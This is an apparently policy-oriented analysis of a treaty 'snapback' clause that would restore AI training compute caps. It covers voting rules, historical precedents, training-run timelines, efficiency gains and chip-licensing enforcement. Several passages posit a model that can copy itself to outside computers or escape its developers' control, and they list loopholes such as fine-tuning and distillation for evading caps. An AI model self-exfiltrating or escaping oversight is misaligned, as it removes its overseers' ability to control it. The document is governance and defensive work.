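| Five votes needed to restore the limits, no veto | Any five parties | Any three parties |
| Limits return unless five vote to stop them, no veto | Any three parties | Any five parties |
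| Limits return unless five vote to stop them, with a veto for the US and China (the Iranian model) | Any three parties, or the US or China alone | Five parties, including both the US and China |
| Limits return unless all seven vote to stop them | Any one party | All seven parties |

The UN Security Council used a reversed default twenty years before the Iran deal, for its sanctions on the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (then Serbia and Montenegro) over the war in Bosnia. *Resolution 1022* (1995) suspended those sanctions indefinitely the day after the warring sides initialled the Dayton peace agreement. Either the High Representative, who oversaw the civilian side of the peace, or the commander of the international force in Bosnia could trigger the sanctions' return by reporting that the Yugoslav or Bosnian Serb authorities were "failing significantly" to meet their obligations. The suspension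 would then end on the fifth day after the Council received the report, unless the Council decided otherwise.

No state could invoke this clause directly or block the return of sanctions alone. Once a report arrived, a decision to keep the sanctions suspended would have needed nine votes and no veto, so any permanent member could have ensured their return by vetoing it. But the commander's report had to come "through the appropriate political authorities", which in practice meant the NATO governments.

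The resolution also contained a second, automatic return, which the text gave the Council no opportunity to stop. If Yugoslavia failed to sign the peace agreement on the appointed date while the other parties were ready to sign, the sanctions would come back on the fifth day after the Secretary-General reported it. Whether a government has signed a document is harder to dispute than whether it is "failing significantly." An AI agreement could similarly reimpose training limits without a vote after a lapse in inspections, but allow a vote to stop the return after a finding that a model is dangerous.

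The Council adopted Resolution 1022 by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining, according to the encyclopedia entry *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1022*. Nobody ever invoked its clause for reimposing sanctions. In July 1996 Western officials threatened to bring the sanctions back if Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb leader whom a UN tribunal had indicted for war crimes, stayed in office, and he gave up his posts. The threat probably helped, but NATO also had tens of thousands of troops in Bosnia at the time, so the threat alone can't explain his departure. The Council ended the sanctions for good that October, after Bosnia held elections.

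The World Trade Organization (WTO) applied a stronger form of the rule to trade disputes. Under the earlier trade system, a ruling took effect only if every government agreed to adopt it, so the loser could block it. Under the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, in force since 1995, members adopt a ruling unless they all agree to reject it. Article 16.4 gives them 60 days to adopt a panel's ruling, unless a party appeals, and Article 17.14 gives them 30 days for a ruling of the Appellate Body, which hears appeals. Rejecting a ruling would require the winner's agreement, and members have never done it.

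The United States disabled the system without changing that rule. The Appellate Body has seven seats, and three judges hear each case. Governments appoint the judges by ordinary consensus, so one government can block an appointment. From 2017 the United States blocked all of them, complaining that the body had exceeded its powers and missed its deadlines. By December 2019 fewer than three judges remained, and the body could no longer hear new appeals. Governments still cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal against it is pending, so a government that loses can appeal to a body with no judges and leave the ruling suspended for as long as it likes. The European Union, China and others have set up a substitute arbitration scheme, which binds only the governments that join it.

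In November 2003 the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended further steps against France and Germany for excessive deficits under EU budget rules, but finance ministers declined to adopt them. In 2011, during the euro-area debt crisis, the EU reversed the voting rule for countries that use the euro. Under Article 6 of Regulation 1173/2011, the Commission can recommend a fine of 0.2 per cent of a country's annual output if the country fails to correct its deficit. The fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of euro-area ministers rejects it within ten days. A qualified majority is at least 55 per cent of the voting states, representing at least 65 per cent of their combined population, and the accused country has no vote.

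From 2011 to 2025 no government paid a fine for an excessive deficit. The best chance of a fine came in July 2016, when ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action. Spain faced a fine of up to about 2.2 billion euros. The Commission then recommended cancelling both fines, and the ministers agreed. The EU has fined Spain 18.9 million euros and Austria 29.8 million, but for misreported regional accounts, under a separate article that uses an ordinary vote. Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, answered "Because it is France" when a journalist asked him in May 2016 why France had received so much leniency.

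In both the WTO and the EU, the reversed default covered only the last step. One government stopped the WTO's rulings by blocking appointments, and the Commission spared Spain and Portugal by declining to propose a fine. An AI agreement would need the same protection at each earlier step. Agency heads and panel members could stay in office until governments agree on their successors, and the restored cap could remain in force during an appeal. Letting any two states invoke the return would help if the agency's head were as lenient toward the United States or China as Juncker was toward France.

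### One invocation under two rules

Suppose an American company has trained a model with 8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is within the raised cap. On day 0, the agency's testers find that the model can copy itself to outside computers. The agency's head invokes the snapback, and all seven parties suspend runs above 10^25 FLOP. On day 20, a different team confirms the danger with a different kind of test, and the parties have until day 30 to vote.

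Four governments want the cap to return. The United States opposes this because its company is in the lead and disputes the tests. Two others rent computing capacity from American firms and abstain to avoid taking sides. The governments hold the same views under both rules below.

| | Ordinary vote | Reversed default |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Restore the 10^25 cap | Stop the return of the 10^25 cap |
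| Votes for, against, abstaining | 4, 1, 2 | 1, 4, 2 |
| Votes needed to pass | 5 | 5 |
| Result on day 30 | Motion fails, training resumes up to 10^27 | Motion fails, the cap falls to 10^25 |

Under the ordinary vote, the United States only has to keep the two undecided governments from supporting the motion. Under the reversed default, it has ten days to win over both of them and two of the four governments that want the cap back.

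The reversed default would impose a needless cap when the tests are wrong. At the error rates assumed earlier, the danger is real in 77 per cent of cases with two positive tests, so the cap would be needless in about one such case in four. In the other three, the ordinary vote would let dangerous training continue. Most governments would probably accept that trade-off after two independent positive tests, but not after one.

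### States that have left or broken the agreement

The United States tried to use the Iran clause in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, but failed because nobody had settled who still counted as a participant. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties partly answers that question for treaties in which a serious breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others, as it would under a limit on AI training. Any party except the one that committed the breach may then suspend its obligations.

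Barring a state in breach from invoking the return or voting on it makes sense if the trigger is a breach, because a state should not benefit from its own violation, but it makes less sense if the trigger is a danger. If a Chinese company broke the cap and discovered that models trained with 3 × 10^27 FLOP escape their developers' control, the other parties would badly need to know. A state in breach could lose its right to invoke and to vote but still be allowed to send evidence to the agency's head, who could then invoke. Inspectors should also have to confirm the breach before the state loses those rights, because otherwise a government could silence a rival just by accusing it.

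A worse problem is that a state about to leave could invoke the snapback, bind the other six to the 10^25 FLOP cap, then withdraw and train at any size. A state should therefore lose the right to invoke on the day it gives notice of withdrawal. A state that has invoked could also give up its right to withdraw for a year. An honest government would lose little by promising this, since it wants everyone to stay under the restored cap.

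### Deterring abusive invocations

A powerful state can sometimes invoke a snapback without evidence and face few consequences. According to a 2024 commentary from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, this was possible under the American law that accompanied the Iran deal. The president had to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying, but the law did not require evidence for refusing. The president could also restore American sanctions by no longer waiving them. In the commentary's view, leaving the deal had no real consequences for the United States.

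A snapback on AI training burdens the invoking state more, but that state could still benefit. While all large runs are paused, a country that is behind can install more chips and continue smaller experiments, so each invocation may narrow the gap by up to a month. If it could invoke the snapback every month, nobody would train above the lower cap.

Drafters could penalize the invoking state in advance, for example by making its companies stop a few weeks before anyone else's. But this would punish honest warnings as much as false ones, and governments may already be too reluctant to give them. The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes no penalty in advance. Its Executive Council can cancel a surprise inspection within 12 hours, by a three-quarters majority, if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes. If the request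 proves abusive, the Council considers whether the accuser should pay for the inspection.

The WTO's Agreement on Safeguards offers a model for limiting repeated use. A government that has raised tariffs to protect an industry from a surge of imports must normally wait at least as long as that measure lasted, and never less than two years, before doing so again for the same product. In the example agreement, a state that had invoked the snapback in bad faith could lose the right to invoke it again for two years. The penalty should apply only if the state invented or concealed evidence, because most alarms that a second test does not confirm will be honest mistakes, and a government that expects punishment for a mistake will stay silent.

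The other protection is a quick review while the restriction is in force. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, for example, would allow emergency restrictions when a catastrophe is imminent, subject to administrative review and limited court review. In the example agreement, the second test provides most of this review within 30 days. The drafters would also have to decide what happens if the test never takes place. If the accused state keeps the testers out, the suspension should continue until they get in, because otherwise the state could end it by waiting. If the invoking state refuses to hand over its evidence, the suspension should end at once.

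### Amodei's proposed regulator

The five principles that Amodei published in November 2026 would let a national agency block a training run without a vote. In September he had suggested two ways to slow frontier AI development. Governments could limit the computing power that companies use for research on new capabilities, or block models that reach a certain capability without matching safeguards. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that Amodei now prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their models safer. The agency would have to follow a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

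Parekh thinks this comes close to a licence to train, since the agency could stop a run even without an imminent danger. That is a wider power than the FRONTIER Act's emergency restrictions. Training would still be the default, because a run continues until the agency acts. Amodei instead proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve its successor. This restriction would start automatically, and according to Mynavi News the agency could extend it. If the agency did nothing, the restriction would end on schedule, whether or not anyone had shown that the model was safe.

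An agency of this kind could act much faster than seven governments, but it could not stop a run in another country. If it blocked an American company while Chinese companies continued, it would face Amodei's own objection to a pause, that authoritarian states might build the technology first. A treaty could treat a block by any party's national regulator as an invocation. That invocation would be more credible than an accusation against a rival, because the government would already have stopped one of its own companies. But a regulator might hesitate to block a run if doing so would suspend large training runs in seven countries.

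Any such law would be hard to pass in the United States before 2029. President Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, notes that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats when the new Congress meets in January. He thinks some Republicans would support an AI bill, but that winning enough of them could mean weakening it until it is of little use. A treaty would also need 67 senators, if all 100 vote, and a president willing to ratify it.

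### Would the United States and China accept it?

The United States and China have both accepted reversed defaults before. The United States joined the WTO at its founding and China joined in 2001, and both voted for the Iran resolution in 2015. Each resisted once the rule worked against it. The United States disabled the WTO's appeals process, and China refused to recognise the return of sanctions on Iran. Both governments treat frontier AI as far more important than a tariff dispute, so they might sign a snapback clause and later refuse to obey it.

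The United States and China are unlikely to sign a version in which any three parties can bring back the limits, because three smaller countries, perhaps with no frontier developers of their own, could then stop training in the two countries that do most of it. A more acceptable rule would be that the limits return after a confirmed danger unless both countries vote against it. Either could then insist on the limits against the other's wishes. The five other parties would have no say if the two agreed to go on training, but they could hardly force both to stop anyway.

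This would still favour whichever country was behind. American companies are usually ahead, so Washington would expect Beijing to support every return to the limits. Beijing has reason to be suspicious too, because American policy may combine cooperation on safety with efforts to keep China behind. Amodei, for example, wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while maintaining its controls on chip exports. China could expect the Americans to insist on the cap as soon as Chinese companies caught up.

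The two governments would probably give up their veto over the 30-day suspension more readily than their veto over the full return of the cap. A month's halt for both countries would put little of the American lead at risk. An open-ended return is harder to accept because either country could keep the cap in place for years by refusing to lift it. The drafters could make the restored cap expire after six months unless the parties renewed it, but then a government that wanted to resume training could just wait for it to expire.

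## How quickly limits return and what they cannot undo

A developer with a million H100-equivalents could train a model at the raised cap of 10^27 FLOP in about a month. If training continued while governments argued over a snapback, the next model could be ready before the lower cap was restored. Lowering the cap would not remove that model or anything else companies had built or learned since the relaxation.

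### How long a run takes

The chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so assume that they reach 40 per cent of an H100's peak of 990 trillion operations a second. In a day of 86,400 seconds, a million of them then perform:

1,000,000 × (990 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the lower cap every day, and at that rate a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 29 days. If the clause gave governments 30 days to object and let training continue in the meantime, a developer could start a run on the day of invocation and finish it before the limits returned. The Iran deal's procedure takes 65 days or more, which would leave time for two runs.

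A cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 290 days, which is near the limit of what a developer would attempt. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, calculates that a developer considering a run longer than about nine months would do better to wait for faster chips and better algorithms.

A million H100-equivalents is a realistic size for a data centre in late 2026, though no known training run has used that many. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the capacity of the Memphis data centre of that name at about 1.11 million H100s. Epoch AI expects its estimates for the largest sites to be within a factor of 1.3 about 80 per cent of the time, so a 10^27 FLOP run that used the whole site would probably take 20 to 34 days. But three companies share Colossus 2, and a data centre does not necessarily work as one training cluster.

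Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the raised cap. That estimate predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* identifies them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, and mentions plans to bring 400,000 online. If those are the same type, OpenAI will have about a million H100-equivalents for its next models.

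The table applies the 40 per cent assumption to clusters of different sizes. The two largest are based on projections by Epoch AI, which estimated that the biggest training run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by late 2027 if past growth continued, and expects Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to reach 3.7 million in early 2028.

| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP | Runs of 10^27 in 65 days |
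|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a million | 100,000 | 2.9 days | 290 days | 0.2 |
| 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, as for Astra | 253,000 | 28 hours | 115 days | 0.6 |
| A million | 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 2.2 |
| All of Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 6 hours | 26 days | 2.5 |
| Largest run projected for late 2027 | 2,500,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 5.6 |
| All of Hyperion, early 2028 | 3,700,000 | 2 hours | 8 days | 8.2 |

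In an independent calculation, Lee (2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*) found that Microsoft's Atlanta site could complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs each month. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the site would need about two months for 10^27. The 40 per cent assumption gives a similar but slightly more cautious estimate of 79 days for the same site.

The treaty must also specify which operations count toward the cap. Chips perform twice as many operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic as in the 16-bit arithmetic assumed here. If all operations counted equally, a developer training in 8-bit would reach 10^27 operations in half the time, though each operation would be less precise.

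### Stop first, decide afterwards

If training continues while the parties decide, a million H100-equivalents can perform 10^27 FLOP during a 30-day objection period, about thirty times as much as if training stops within 24 hours. The 30-day suspension in the example agreement should therefore take effect within a day of the first flag. The second test and the vote can then take the rest of the month without new training adding to the danger.

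A company can carry out a stop in less than a day, but a government would struggle to order one that quickly. OpenAI's manual stop in September took about two and a half hours, which was slow by its own standard. Governments would therefore need to draft the stop orders before they raised the cap.

The main objection is the cost of leaving chips idle after a false alarm. Epoch puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion. If its owner writes that off over five years, an idle month costs about $600 million. The actual loss would be smaller because the site could still serve customers and run experiments below 10^25 FLOP. For most flags, that cost is tolerable if a large developer faces one about every two years.

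A fixed deadline in hours would also allow more training as clusters grow. Epoch finds that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It expects no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, then a return to the trend. Drafters could instead require training to stop before the largest registered cluster can perform another 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The deadline would then be about 21 hours for a cluster of a million H100-equivalents and under 6 hours for Hyperion.

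Stopping quickly does not help if the tests come too late. If reviews are quarterly, a developer with a million H100-equivalents could complete three runs at the raised cap between reviews. The agreement could tie tests to compute as well as to the calendar, so that each run pauses for testing at, say, 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers already save copies of a model regularly during training, and testers could examine one of those.

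### What remains after the cap returns

Under the Iran deal, inspectors could weigh a uranium stockpile, and Iran could ship the surplus abroad. A training run, by contrast, produces a file of weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Its developer will hold several copies, cloud companies may hold others, and a stolen copy would not appear in any inventory.

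A snapback cannot recall model weights that a developer has already published. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, has cyber capabilities that the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. So if a dangerous cyber capability appears in a closed model, the parties have perhaps half a year to restore the cap before someone publishes a model that matches it. After that, restoring the cap can only prevent more dangerous models.

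Existing models can also do more work each year without further training. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the parties restored the cap but left existing models in service, far more copies of them would be running a year later.

Chips bought since the relaxation would also remain. The computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total installed computing power grew at the same pace during a two-year relaxation, it would end up about six times larger. A developer with a constant share of it could then break the restored cap with a 10^27 run in under five days, down from 29. Many of these chips would belong to companies that do not develop frontier models. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less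 than half the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The staff would also keep what they had learned before a halt. Engineers who have completed a training run at 10^27 operations know which settings fail and how to keep hundreds of thousands of chips working together. Some of them might move to a country outside the agreement.

### Why 10^25 would permit more than before

A compute cap weakens as developers learn to do more with the same compute, and no inventory would record this loss. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a run of 10^25 FLOP after two years does the work that took 3 × 3 × 10^25 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP before. Restoring the cap at its old number would then permit models that once needed nine times as much compute.

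A threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability is near the low end of current estimates. Epoch uses threefold as a median, with a range of two to six, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same range based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale and estimates a fall of about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

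MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates catch-up progress at 16-fold to 60-fold a year, and its author expects about 20-fold over the following year, with a range of 2-fold to 200-fold. The post looks at the most efficient models that match a capability others have already reached. That is the right comparison for a restored cap, because governments would worry about someone reproducing a known danger with a small training run. But the 60-fold figure depends on subjective weights for the different capability levels, and some of the most efficient models probably learned from the outputs of larger ones.

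| Yearly efficiency gain | After one year, 10^25 does the work of | After two years | Years until 10^25 does the work of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 2.6 |
| 20-fold | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^27 | 1.5 |

The right-hand column shows how long it would take for the restored cap to permit everything the raised cap permitted on its first day. At a sixfold gain, it would take less than three years after the relaxation for a snapback to be too late to restore the old level of risk.

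The work by Ho and colleagues also allows an estimate in terms of capability. They model a system's score, C, as

C = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the gain in score from more compute, estimated at about 0.168, and b is the quality of the algorithms, which adds about 0.3 a year. Raising the cap a hundredfold adds 0.168 × ln(100), or about 0.77. Two years of better algorithms add about 0.6, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. So after two years, the restored cap would permit models that score about 0.6 higher than those it permitted during the first halt, and restoring it would undo only a little more than half of the combined gain from the relaxation and the better algorithms. This estimate is rough, since the yearly gain from algorithms could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

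These calculations may overstate the problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that larger training runs, rather than the passage of time, may explain most measured algorithmic progress. In its analysis, two innovations could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more as runs get larger. If that pattern holds, part of what developers learn at 10^27 FLOP will be of little use at 10^25. However, the evidence is partly extrapolated and predates the reasoning models that have driven much of the progress since 2024. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test whether efficiency improves at different rates at different scales.

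### Which runs and models the limits cover

A training cap applies only to future training. If testers find a model that can copy itself, restoring the cap prevents companies from training another but does not affect the existing one. The snapback clause therefore needs rules for all models companies trained while the limits were lifted.

Unfinished runs are the most urgent case. If developers could finish runs already under way, they would start as many as possible at the first rumour of a bad test result. Stopping the runs is not enough, because a run halted at 6 × 10^26 FLOP has already produced a working model, trained with 60 times the compute that the restored cap allows. The Iran deal protected completed business better than unfinished contracts, but an AI agreement has no reason to make that distinction and should treat a half-trained model like a finished one.

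Models that a company has finished but not released are the hardest to oversee. They are likely to be the company's strongest, and outsiders may not know they exist. The company could keep using such a model internally for months without breaking any limit on training. The agreement should require developers to register every model above 10^25 FLOP when they train it, because a register compiled after the snapback would include only the models that developers chose to disclose.

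Withdrawing models already in use would hurt customers who had done nothing wrong, and a rule that withdrew every model above the restored cap would go too far. A cap of 10^25 FLOP, for example, would cover the original GPT-4, released in 2023, which Epoch AI lists among the models trained with more than that amount. A finding about a new model should not shut down one that has been in ordinary use for years. A narrower rule would cover only models trained since the limits were relaxed. It would immediately withdraw the model that triggered the snapback, and withdraw the others only if tests found the same danger in them.

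Developers could get around the cap entirely by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. A developer could take a model trained with 8 × 10^26 FLOP, add 9 × 10^24 more, and argue that the new run was below the limit. Post-training can matter more than the original run. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training, which gave better returns. GPT-5 still scores well above GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale.

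The cap should therefore count all the compute that went into a model, including the compute used to train any model it started from. Applied strictly, this rule would also stop developers from repairing a dangerous model, since repairs require fine-tuning. The agreement could allow small repair runs, for instance up to 10^23 FLOP, if inspectors approved them in advance. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, is a similar loophole. A 10^25 FLOP run could transfer much of what a 10^27 FLOP model had learned, so the agreement should also bar training on the outputs of models above the limit.

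The last choice concerns AI systems that do AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if AI systems can improve the software behind their successors in a feedback loop, hardware would not constrain progress and very dangerous capabilities could emerge suddenly. It is uncertain whether the loop would keep accelerating, but a much weaker effect would still undermine the cap. If AI researchers raised the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to sixfold, it would take 2.6 years instead of 4.2 for 10^25 FLOP to achieve what initially took 10^27.

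Companies are increasingly using AI for this work. Epoch reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. If a snapback did not restrict this use, the strongest models trained while the limits were lifted could keep weakening the restored limit.

### Sealing weights, limiting use and lowering the cap

Sealing a model would take it out of use while preserving the investment in it. The developer would encrypt the weights and destroy its other copies, and inspectors would record a digital fingerprint of the sealed file. The decryption key could be split so that any five of the seven parties could restore it together. Companies would probably accept sealing more readily than deletion, because they would get the model back if the parties lifted the cap again. Researchers could also open the sealed model under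 supervision to find out what had gone wrong.

When a model is sealed, inspectors can confirm that the sealed copy exists but not that there are no others. A stolen copy, or one the developer had hidden, would still work. Sealing also makes cheating faster, because a government that got hold of the key would have the model the same day. After deletion, it would need 29 days on a million H100-equivalents to train another. Deletion is safer for the model that set off the alarm, once researchers have finished with it, and sealing suits the others.

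Limits on use can apply to models that stay in service. The parties could cap the number of copies that run at once, keep them off the open internet or bar them from AI research. These rules work only where the developer runs the model on its own or a partner's computers, so they don't restrict models whose weights have been published. A ban on research use is also hard to define, because the same coding agent can fix a payroll program or a training program. Inspectors would find it easier to measure and cap the total computing power that a developer's research staff use for AI agents.

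To account for better algorithms, a snapback could divide the original cap by the efficiency gained since the relaxation, which would restore roughly the old level of capability for new models. If efficiency tripled each year for two years, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would return as 10^25 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, the new cap would be about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

A cap that low would affect many more organisations. The runs behind DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, at 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, would both exceed it. Inspectors would also have to watch much smaller clusters. It takes about 10,000 H100-equivalents to perform 10^25 FLOP in a month, but only about 1,000 to perform 1.1 × 10^24. At the price Scher and colleagues use, the chips cost about $300 million for the first cluster and about $30 million for the second, which many universities and medium-sized companies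 could afford. If the parties kept lowering the cap to match sixfold or twentyfold gains, they would soon need to inspect clusters they could not find.

Governments would also argue over how fast efficiency is improving, since credible estimates run from twofold to twentyfold a year. They could agree on a rate before the relaxation, for example by dividing the old cap of 10^25 FLOP by three for each year that has passed, with a floor of 10^24 FLOP that would apply from just after the second year. If efficiency is improving more than threefold a year, this would correct for only part of the gain, but it would be much better than returning to 10^25 unchanged.

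During the suspension, inspectors could test a proposed cap by training a model at that limit with the best methods available and looking for the danger that prompted the suspension. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes only about three days on 100,000 H100-equivalents. If inspectors found the danger, the cap would need to be lower. To show that the cap was low enough, they would need developers' private training methods, which developers guard closely. A test using only published methods could show only that the cap was too high.

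## Enforcing the restored limits on chips, companies and states

Once the cap has legally returned to 10^25 FLOP, someone still has to make developers obey it. Russia and China refused to apply the restored sanctions on Iran in 2025, and the snapback clause gave nobody the means to compel them. Drafters can reduce that risk by choosing enforcement methods that require few new decisions. A chip that stops working when its licence expires requires none, though if several governments hold keys to the licence, one of them may have to withhold its key. Controls on chip supply depend on a handful of exporting countries, and national laws depend on each government's willingness to stop its own companies.

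### Chips that stop when a licence runs out

A chip licence is a small file that permits a fixed amount of computing. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version for chips already in use. Manufacturers would add it by updating the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. The licence cycle works like this:

1. The owner sends a regulator the chip's identity number and asks for a licence.
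2. The regulator writes a file containing that identity number, a serial number and a quantity of clock cycles, then signs it with a secret key.
3. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key. It also checks that the file is meant for this chip and has a higher serial number than any licence used before.
4. The chip records the serial number, so that the owner cannot use the file twice, and adds the permitted cycles to a meter.
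5. The meter runs down as the chip works. At zero the chip looks for another licence and, if it finds none, stops computing.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a sample licence that covers 10^15 clock cycles, which an H100 would use up in about six days. According to the paper, a regulator could also set the allowance in FLOP, and the owner could bring the licence file on a physical drive to a chip with no internet connection.

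The regulator restores the limits by refusing to sign new licences. Training then continues until the outstanding licences run out. At the speeds assumed earlier, a million H100-equivalents with six days left could still perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of a run at the raised cap. One-day licences would cut that to 3.4 × 10^25. But the H100 may have room to record only tens or hundreds of used licences, because it stores each record by permanently burning a bit of memory. With 100 free bits and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last at least 18 days. Owners could also save up unused licences for a halt, so Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

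The firmware design can only turn a chip on or off, so it would cut off chips that answer customers' questions along with those that train models. No government would shut down every AI service in the country over one test result, so a snapback needs finer control. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that would not train a model above a compute threshold unless it had passed safety checks. Such chips could enforce both caps from the example agreement, returning to 10^25 whenever a licence for 10^27 expired. This would be difficult because each chip can meter only its own work, and a large run is spread over many thousands of them. A cruder method would be to license only the high-speed links between chips, which large training runs need far more than customer services do.

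In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes moving the lock from the firmware into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small security blocks would each control an essential operation, such as routing data, and 10,000 of them would take up about half a per cent of a chip the size of an H100. Each block would start with an allowance of zero when the power comes on, generate a random number, and accept only a licence that the regulator has signed for that number. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without breaking the chip.

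Nobody has built either system. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 already has the necessary security features. Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could develop a working firmware version in about six months and deploy it within a year, while a hardware version would take two to four years. The closest thing to a real trial came in 2021, when Nvidia tried to slow cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. Within weeks, the company accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model. The same could happen to a chip licence, because the chip runs any firmware its manufacturer has signed.

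### Keys that several governments hold

If a single national regulator signs the licences, its government can keep signing them after the cap returns. For example, an American regulator that disputed the evidence could keep American chips running. Petrie proposes requiring several signatures, for instance from two-thirds of the approved regulators. *Mechanisms to Verify* suggests that each side of an agreement could sign the other's licences, so licences for American training runs would carry a Chinese signature and vice versa. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls this kind of shared control "akin to distributing a veto".

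How widely it spreads the veto depends on the number of signatures. With seven parties, three possible rules work out as follows:

| Signatures needed to renew | Who can stop large runs | Keys a thief would need | Lost keys that would block renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | Any one party | Seven | One |
| Any five | Any three parties | Five | Three |
| The US, China and one other | The US or China alone, or the other five together | Three, including the American and Chinese keys | The American or the Chinese key, or the other five |

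The second rule gives the same result as a vote in which the limits return unless five parties object, but the result takes effect without anyone having to recognise it.

However, the cryptography cannot check whether a trigger has occurred. A government could withhold its signature during a tariff dispute and halt every large training run in the world without claiming that any model was dangerous. Drafters could limit the damage by creating two kinds of licence, one for ordinary use that each government signs alone for its own territory, and one for large training runs that needs the joint signature. They could also penalise an unexplained refusal to sign as a bad-faith invocation.

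If the lock is in firmware, the manufacturer can remove it by signing an update, so Washington could order Nvidia to unlock American chips and Beijing could order Huawei to unlock Chinese ones. Petrie's hardware design avoids this by fixing the regulators' public keys in the circuits at the factory. Inspectors would take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips to detect a hidden bypass.

### The hardwired pause and the supply of chips

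Licences work only on chips that contain the lock, but governments also already exercise some control over which chips exist. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands requires permits to export the machines. The campaign group PauseAI claims in *Building the Pause Button* that they have remote kill switches. In the United States, the executive can change supply rules without new legislation. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in 2025 and allowed them again within months (Phenomenal World, 2025). This power makes it easy for officials to restore controls in a snapback, but also to lift them.

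In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", which would use the supply of chips to stop frontier training for about ten years. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it to the science magazine Nautilus. Factories would switch from making chips that can train new models to making inference-only chips, which can only run existing ones.

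To train a model, chips run text through it, calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error, store the new weights, and repeat this many times. To answer a question, they need only the first step, so an inference-only chip restricts the operations that the other steps require. Designers could also make the chip run only models that had passed safety tests.

An extreme form already exists in the HC1, a chip from the Toronto company Taalas that has one finished model permanently etched into its silicon, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. A small writable memory holds the conversation and minor adjustments to the model, but a customer who wants a different model has to buy a new chip. Taalas claims a speed of about 17,000 tokens a second, which it says is roughly 74 times that of an Nvidia H200. The HC1's model, Llama 3.1 8B, has only 8 billion weights. At the same density,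 a model with a trillion weights would fill about 125 chips. AMD announced in August that it would buy Taalas, as Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) reports.

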